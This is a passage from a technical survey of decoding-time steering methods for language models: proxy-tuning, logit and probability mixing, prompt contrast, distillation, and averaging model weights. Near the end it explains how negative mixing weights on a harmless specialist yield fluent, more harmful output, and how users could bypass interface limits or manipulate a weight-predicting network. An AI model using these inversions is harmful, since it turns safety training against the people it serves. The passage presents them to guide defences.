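Liu, Han and colleagues faced both obstacles with GPT-3.5, which returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and always started a new reply instead of continuing a partial one. This limited them to multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers. They used a small model trained on recent news to update GPT-3.5's answers about current events, which raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. Even this small gain is probably inflated, because they chose the news articles by searching for the test questions.

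Different vocabularies make it harder to mix models' outputs, but don't rule it out. *ALIGNBEAM* (Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) combines specialist models with a small, safety-trained model from another family. At each mixed step, it turns the safe model's 50 most likely tokens into text and splits that text into the specialist's tokens. About 12% of tokens don't correspond to a single token in the other vocabulary, and the default version drops them. The paper's title refers to logit mixing, but its formula averages probabilities, so the argument from the KL penalty doesn't apply.

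ALIGNBEAM saves computation by mixing model outputs only for the opening of an answer, usually six tokens, after which the specialist model generates the rest alone. With one candidate answer, it takes about twice as long as ordinary generation, and with three it takes five times as long. Across five pairs of models, the average refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. For Llama-3.1-8B, refusals on a set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests also rose, from 11.0% to 22.3%.

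Mixing only the first few tokens works here because they often determine whether a model refuses. It is less reliable for other purposes, and even for refusals, six tokens were sometimes too few. A mathematics model began by refusing but then gave the harmful answer, so Chawla and colleagues mixed its first 20 tokens instead.

Another solution is to convert each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte, so that all models use the same units. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) used this approach to steer Llama-3.1-8B with two small OLMo 2 models from a different family. The combination consistently did better than either the untuned Llama or the small tuned model. But byte-level mixing can be slow, as the timings from Chan and colleagues showed.

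### Steering a large model with small ones

If the main expense is running several large models, one option is to let small models supply the training for a single large one. This is the purpose of proxy-tuning, the method of Liu, Han and colleagues. It computes the next-token probabilities as

softmax( large untuned logits + small tuned logits − small untuned logits )

The difference between the two small models' logits is how much tuning changed each token's score, and the method adds this difference to the large model's logits. The coefficients 1, 1 and −1 sum to one, so this is logit mixing with a negative weight. In the KL theory, the small pair supplies an implied reward and the large untuned model is the reference model.

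In 2024, Liu, Han and colleagues tested proxy-tuning on Llama 2. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version to steer the 70-billion-parameter base model. AlpacaFarm measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of an older model. GSM tests school mathematics. The last two columns come from TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions.

| Model | AlpacaFarm wins | GSM accuracy | Toxic answers | Multiple choice | True and informative |
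|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, tuned | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B, untuned | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B, directly tuned | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

Proxy-tuning reportedly closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and directly tuned 70B models, but results varied widely. It surpassed direct tuning on the last measure but closed only about half the gap in mathematics. By the same calculation, the small chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap, so much of the improvement comes from abilities the small model already had.

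In three of four programming tests, a proxy-tuned 13B or 70B model did worse than the 7B coding model used to steer it.

Helper models slow generation more when they are larger relative to the main model. When the models ran one after another, generating 512 tokens took 41.6 seconds with a proxy-tuned 13B model and 16.4 seconds with a directly tuned one, a slowdown of about 2.5 times. For the 70B model, the times were 88.2 and 55.7 seconds, a slowdown of about 1.6 times. Both slowdowns are larger than expected from the parameter counts, since adding two 7B models should increase the arithmetic by a factor of about 2.1 for the 13B model and 1.2 for the 70B model.

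Proxy-tuning changed the large model's top choice at only 14% to 25% of tokens, depending on the task, and most often near the start of the answer. This suggests that software could skip the small models at many steps. But Liu, Han and colleagues found that steering only the first few tokens had limited success, because the untuned model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

To balance several objectives, a developer could add the weighted changes from several small specialists to one large model. Three 7B specialists, their shared 7B reference model and a 70B base have 98 billion parameters in total, compared with 210 billion for three 70B specialists. Liu, Han and colleagues used only one tuned model at a time, so their results don't show how well combining several would balance conflicting objectives.

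### Several prompts to one model

Multi-objective contrastive alignment (MCA) doesn't require training specialist models. In *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, Fu, Hou and colleagues (2025) give one model two prompts for each objective: an expert prompt that encourages the desired behaviour and an adversarial prompt that encourages the opposite. For each candidate token, MCA divides the token's probability under the expert prompt by its probability under the adversarial prompt, then takes a weighted sum of these ratios across objectives. It also rules out tokens that are very unlikely under the expert prompt. Because MCA adds the ratios instead of multiplying them, it isn't strictly logit mixing when there are several objectives.

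To prepare the prompts, a language model writes answers to a few sample questions and a reward model scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers serve as examples for the next round. A proprietary model then compares the best and worst answers and writes instructions that would encourage each kind. A developer therefore still needs a reward model for every objective, but can add an objective without training the language model.

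MCA keeps only one set of weights in memory, but each prompt needs its own forward pass and its own cache. Three objectives would normally take six passes per token. In one set of tests, Fu and colleagues reduced this to four by sharing a single adversarial prompt among the three objectives. MCA can therefore take more computation per token than mixing three trained specialists.

The table shows the rewards when Fu and colleagues aimed at one objective at a time, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each trained model specializes in one objective.

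| Model | Phi-2, helpful | Phi-2, harmless | Llama 2 7B, helpful | Llama 2 7B, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 1.43 | −0.53 | 0.47 | −0.17 |
| Untuned with MCA | 1.76 | −0.20 | 1.03 | −0.03 |
| Trained with PPO | 1.85 | −0.41 | 2.68 | 2.77 |
| Trained with PPO, plus MCA | 1.95 | 0.15 | 2.86 | 2.80 |

Prompts did about as well as training on Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, but training worked far better on Llama 2, especially for harmlessness. MCA slightly improved the trained models, so it may be more useful as an addition to specialists than as a replacement for them. Fu and colleagues used the same kind of reward model to guide the prompts and score the results, and they found that its helpfulness score became more closely tied to answer length as they refined the examples. Some of the measured gain may therefore reflect longer answers.

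### Distilling the mixture into one model

A developer who has chosen a balance λ can distil the mixture into one model by training it to match the mixed probabilities at each token of the training text. Zhu and colleagues did this with a small reasoning model and DeepScaleR.

They trained for only 200 steps, with 16 examples per step, whereas training DeepScaleR took 3,800 hours of computation on A100 chips. They also tested the distilled models on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

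| Model | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 80.2% | 4,699 |
| Distilled, λ = 0.5 | 83.7% | 3,734 |
| DeepScaleR | 85.2% | 3,030 |
| Distilled, λ = 1.5 | 85.2% | 2,982 |
| Distilled, λ = 5 | 84.0% | 2,844 |
| Distilled, λ = 10 | 81.6% | 2,713 |

Shorter answers also save computation, but shortening them further reduced accuracy. Zhu and colleagues report that a second round of distillation cut the number of tokens by 54.6% without loss of performance. That is roughly true relative to the reference model, but accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition was 29.2%, compared with 37.5% for DeepScaleR. A third round lowered it to 14.6%. The comparison leaves out the original mixtures, so it doesn't show how much quality the distillation itself loses.

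Distillation loses the main advantage of mixing because every new balance needs another training run, even if a short one. Training also needs enough memory for the new model and all the models it imitates. The same procedure could combine a helpful and a harmless specialist, but Zhu and colleagues only mixed different strengths of a single alignment run. Liu and colleagues used DeRa to choose a penalty before retraining, which also means users don't have to wait for two models to run.

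## How precisely can each method be steered?

A coefficient of 0.7 gives an objective 70% of the influence only under special conditions. With logit mixing, the objective's share also depends on the scale of each reward and the strength of its KL penalty. With weight averaging, it depends on how sharply each reward falls as the parameters move away from their best values for that reward. With either method, developers have to test the result to check a setting. Mixing allows more frequent and more extreme changes than averaging, which makes it more flexible but harder to test and easier to misuse.

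### Unequal penalties change the weights in a mixture

The proof that logit mixing gives the best trade-off assumes the same β for every model. If model i has its own β_i, its probabilities are proportional to π_ref · exp(R_i/β_i), and mixing the logits gives

π_w ∝ π_ref · exp(w₁R₁/β₁ + … + w_N R_N/β_N)

Each reward's actual share is therefore proportional to w_i/β_i. Suppose a developer gives a helpful model with β = 0.2 a weight of 0.7, and a harmless model with β = 0.05 a weight of 0.3. Dividing gives 3.5 and 6, so helpfulness counts for only 37% and harmlessness for 63%. The harmless model had a weaker penalty, so it moved further from the reference model and has more influence on the mixture.

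To get the intended 70:30 balance, the developer can multiply each intended share by its β and rescale, which gives weights of about 0.90 and 0.10. The mixture is then the best model for the 70:30 reward with a penalty of 0.155, the average of the two βs weighted by the intended shares. Adding the reference model to the mixture, as in DeRa, would change this penalty.

Reward scales matter in the same way. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying a reward and its β by the same positive number leaves the best model unchanged. So scoring harmlessness from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 without changing β has the same effect as dividing β by 10.

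From a trained model, a developer can recover only the ratio R_i/β_i, which equals log(π_i/π_ref) plus a constant. Even without knowing how the model was trained, the developer can compute this log-ratio for several answers to the same prompt. The more the values vary, the more influence the model gets per unit of weight.

These results assume perfect training. A model whose training stops early stays closer to the reference model than its β implies, so it may have less influence than the formula predicts.

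### Curvature changes the best averaging coefficients

Rame and colleagues derive a similar rule for weight averaging from a simplified model, in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its best parameters θ_i:

R_i(θ) = R_i(θ_i) − η_i ‖θ − θ_i‖²

The number η_i measures the curvature of reward i. The weighted reward has zero slope at its maximum, so the terms w_i η_i (θ − θ_i) sum to zero there. Solving for θ gives an average of the θ_i with coefficients proportional to w_i η_i, the preference times the curvature.

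With equal preferences and curvatures of 1 and 4, the second model should get a coefficient of 0.8 because its reward falls four times as fast with distance. If the models are one unit apart, equal coefficients leave the weighted reward 0.625 below its value when both rewards are at their maximums. Coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 reduce this gap to 0.4.

Real rewards curve differently in different directions, so each parameter has its own best coefficient and a single number for the whole model is a compromise. Rame and colleagues also analyse this case for two quadratic rewards. The best single coefficient for the second model is

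w₂D₂ / (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

where D₁ is the drop in the first reward on switching from the first model to the second, and D₂ is the drop in the second reward on switching the other way. A developer can measure both drops by scoring the two trained models, before averaging anything.

With equal preferences and equal drops, the loss from the compromise is at most 3% of D₁ if the two rewards' curvatures differ by no more than a factor of 2 in any direction. If they differ by up to a factor of 10, the loss can be up to 17% of D₁.

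But the quadratic model can fail badly. In the three-objective Helpful Assistant test by Shi and colleagues, the two drops were similar within each pair of models, which suggests roughly equal coefficients for equal preferences. Yet coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 gave the best mixed soup. The soup with equal coefficients also did worse than the average of the three original models, which is impossible if the rewards are quadratic in this way.

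Another option is to learn the coefficients. *RecSoup* (2026), which averages recommendation models, reports worse Pareto fronts when it used the preference weights directly as coefficients.

### Do higher weights give higher scores?

A coefficient can still be a useful control if raising it reliably raises the score for its objective. *Merge and Guide* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that averaging weights gives less direct control than changing the predictions, because the path from parameters to output is long and complex.

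The Helpful Assistant scores show little difference of this kind. Across the ten mixed settings, there are 120 comparisons where an objective has a higher weight in one setting than in another. The setting with the higher weight also had the higher score in 107 of them for MOD and 105 for rewarded soups.

Many of the exceptions arose because the other weights changed too. With a weight of 0.1 on humour, MOD scored 0.74 for humour when harmlessness had most of the weight, but −0.04 when helpfulness did. The harmlessness model happened to score fairly well for humour, while the helpfulness model scored badly.

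For the same reason, equal weights don't necessarily give equal results. The table shows each method's score when the three weights were equal, on a scale where 0% is the lowest single-aim model's score and 100% is the highest.

| Objective | MOD | Rewarded soup |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 36% | 48% |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 49% |
| Humour | 53% | 43% |

The soup looks more balanced, but with equal weights the goal is the highest total reward, and the individual rewards that produce it may be lopsided. The harmless and humorous models did fairly well on each other's rewards and poorly on helpfulness, so giving up some helpfulness can raise the total.

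Equal changes in a coefficient may also produce unequal changes in a score. When Rame and colleagues averaged two captioning models, BLEU1 changed roughly linearly with the coefficient and ROUGE roughly quadratically. In their image-generation tests, giving 10% or 20% of the weight to a model trained on one aesthetic reward also raised the score on the other reward.

### Searching for averaging coefficients

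If a formula can't supply the coefficients, the developer has to search for them. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, do this with a method called MOBO-Merge:

1. Test a few averaged models with different coefficients.
2. For each objective, fit a statistical model that predicts the score at untested coefficients and estimates its own uncertainty.
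3. Build and test the average that should enlarge the front the most.
4. Update the predictions and repeat until the budget runs out.

For both Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, they combined a version specialised in following instructions with one specialised in mathematics, then added a third model and a coding test. The search used 30% of the test questions, and the table shows hypervolume on the rest. Higher values are better, but they are comparable only within a row. The last two columns show results when each of four groups of layers can have its own coefficients.

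| Models combined | One setting for all layers, MOBO-Merge | One setting for all layers, random search | Four layer groups, MOBO-Merge | Four layer groups, random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 0.0659 | 0.0664 | 0.0737 | 0.0677 |
| Three Qwen | 0.0131 | 0.0129 | 0.0161 | 0.0144 |
| Two Llama | 0.1036 | 0.1017 | 0.1057 | 0.0879 |
| Three Llama | 0.0430 | 0.0367 | 0.0634 | 0.0289 |

MOBO-Merge did better than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons, which covered three merging methods. With two models and one coefficient for all layers, there is only one number to choose, and MOBO-Merge had almost no advantage, so a simple grid search is probably enough. Using separate coefficients for groups of layers enlarged the Pareto front by 2% to 47% under MOBO-Merge, as one would expect if a single coefficient is a compromise between layers.

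MOBO-Merge tested 100 averages plus at least 4 to 18 initial ones, while random search tested only 100, so the extra tests may explain the smallest differences. Testing more than 100 averages is also a lot for a developer whose tests are slow or expensive. None of the objectives was harmlessness.

### How often can the setting change?

| Setting changes | Weight averaging | Logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
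| Once per deployment | Save one averaged model | Fix the weights in the software |
| For each user | Save a model for each setting, or combine adapters while running | Store a few numbers for each user |
| For each prompt | Practical mainly with adapters | Choose new weights for each prompt |
| For each token | Impractical, because the attention cache depends on the parameters | Choose new weights for each token |

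The theory of logit mixing allows different weights for different prompts, because the formula for the best model applies to each prompt separately. If the weights change partway through an answer, the mixture is generally no longer the best model for any fixed weighting of the rewards.

In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that users often struggle to choose weights for each prompt. The researchers train a small network to predict suitable weights from the prompt. The training data consists of pairs of answers in which people preferred one. Several reward models score the preferred answer, and softmax turns the scores into target weights. In the simplest version, scores of 2 for accuracy and 1 for creativity become weights of 73% and 27%.

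This method assumes that an objective matters more for a prompt if the preferred answer scores highly on it. That is questionable, because a good answer to a cooking question may score highly for harmlessness even though harmlessness hardly matters for that question. The target weights also depend on the scale of each reward.

In the main test, Liu, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on four rewards, weighting them either equally for every prompt or by the predicted weights. The predicted weights raised the win rate from 44.2% to 63.5% on Arena-Hard and from 41.4% to 47.3% on AlpacaEval 2. However, the equal-weight model was a weak baseline. On Arena-Hard, it scored below both supervised fine-tuning alone (48.5%) and ordinary PPO (55.3%).

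They also present a theorem as proof that predicted weights are better, but it gives only a lower limit on how far each approach falls short of the best result. For predicted weights, that limit shrinks towards zero as the training data grows, though the actual shortfall could still be large.

Liu, Xu and colleagues used the predicted weights either during training or in the prompt for a model trained to take them as input. A developer could also use them to set the weights of a logit mixture, but these experiments don't show how well that would work.

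### Coefficients below zero or above one

Preference weights normally lie between 0 and 1, but the formula for logit mixing also works for other values that sum to one. With weights of 5 and −4, the mixture is the best model for 5R₁ − 4R₂, so it favours answers that score badly on the second reward.

Such weights have legitimate uses, and DeRa and proxy-tuning both rely on them. They can also arise when models train on blends of rewards, as in the Bone Soup method of Xie and colleagues. If one model trains on a 60:40 blend and the other on a 40:60 blend, a 70:30 balance requires coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) allows a zero or negative weight on a reward in case the reward model is badly misaligned with the true goal.

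Shi and colleagues tested negative weights on the helpful and harmless models from their Safety Alignment task. The table shows the scores for MOD. Higher scores mean less harmful or more helpful outputs. The two weights sum to one, so a harmlessness weight of −4 goes with a helpfulness weight of 5.

| Harmlessness weight | Harmlessness score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.26 | 7.28 |
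| −1 | −11.96 | 7.45 |
| −2 | −13.47 | 8.59 |
| −3 | −13.78 | 8.68 |
| −4 | −14.88 | 7.49 |

The answers became more harmful at every step, and the published examples remained fluent. Weight averaging stopped producing meaningful answers once the harmlessness weight reached −2, and at −4 it produced only repetition.

Averaging probably fails here because coefficients of 5 and −4 put the averaged parameters too far from the original models, beyond the helpful model by four times the distance between the two. In the Taylor formula for the gap between averaging and mixing, the factor α(1 − α)/2 then has an absolute value of 10, which is 80 times its maximum for coefficients between 0 and 1. Subtracting parameters can work over shorter distances, and Rame and colleagues report that it can remove some unwanted behaviours.

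### Who should be allowed to set the weights?

These results did not require training a harmful model. Shi and colleagues conclude that a model trained for a reward also learns what the opposite reward would favour. Anyone with full control of the weights can therefore use a harmless model to make a mixture more harmful. A service that lets users adjust a mixture should enforce limits on its own servers, since users may be able to bypass limits in the interface.

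The service needs a minimum weight for harmlessness as well as a ban on negative weights, because the harmlessness score was already −8.26 when the harmless model had no weight. The developer should choose that minimum by testing for harmful answers, since a minimum of 0.3 doesn't guarantee a 30% share if the βs or reward scales differ. Rame and colleagues also support "personalization within bounds", and suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set those bounds.

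Anyone who has copies of the separate models can ignore these limits. Releasing only the averaged model keeps the harmless specialist private, so outsiders can't subtract that specialist alone. An outsider who also has the reference model could still mix the two with a negative weight on the averaged model, but this would work against all of the averaged model's objectives at once.

### Testing one model or a whole family

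A developer can test an averaged model before release and then give every user the same parameters. This also works for a mixture that combines the models in fixed proportions. But an adjustable mixture is effectively a different model at each setting.

Good behaviour at the tested settings doesn't guarantee good behaviour between them. Suppose the software in the household cleaners example always picks the most likely first token. With logit mixing, the response then starts with "Sorry" if the helpful model's weight is below about 0.39, with "For" between 0.39 and 0.61, and with "Bleach" above that. Raising the weight from 0.61 to 0.62 replaces a cautious opening with a direct list.

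Averaging has the same problem if users choose the coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues warn that small changes in a coefficient can change behaviour qualitatively. In the Gemma 3 experiment on alignment and calibration, moving the last tenth of the way to the instruction-tuned model changed the ToxiGen score by 28 points.

*From Parameter to Representation* (2025) found a similar weakness in Pareto Merging, an earlier method for making adjustable merged models. As the preference moved gradually from one image task to another, Pareto Merging's performance collapsed for several pairs of tasks. A developer who tested only a few pairs could have missed these collapses. They aren't inevitable, since the performance of the paper's own method changed smoothly for every pair.

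One solution is to offer users a few presets and test each one as if it were a separate model. If a network chooses the weights for each prompt, the tests have to cover that network too, because a user might be able to word a harmful request so that the network gives harmlessness a low weight.
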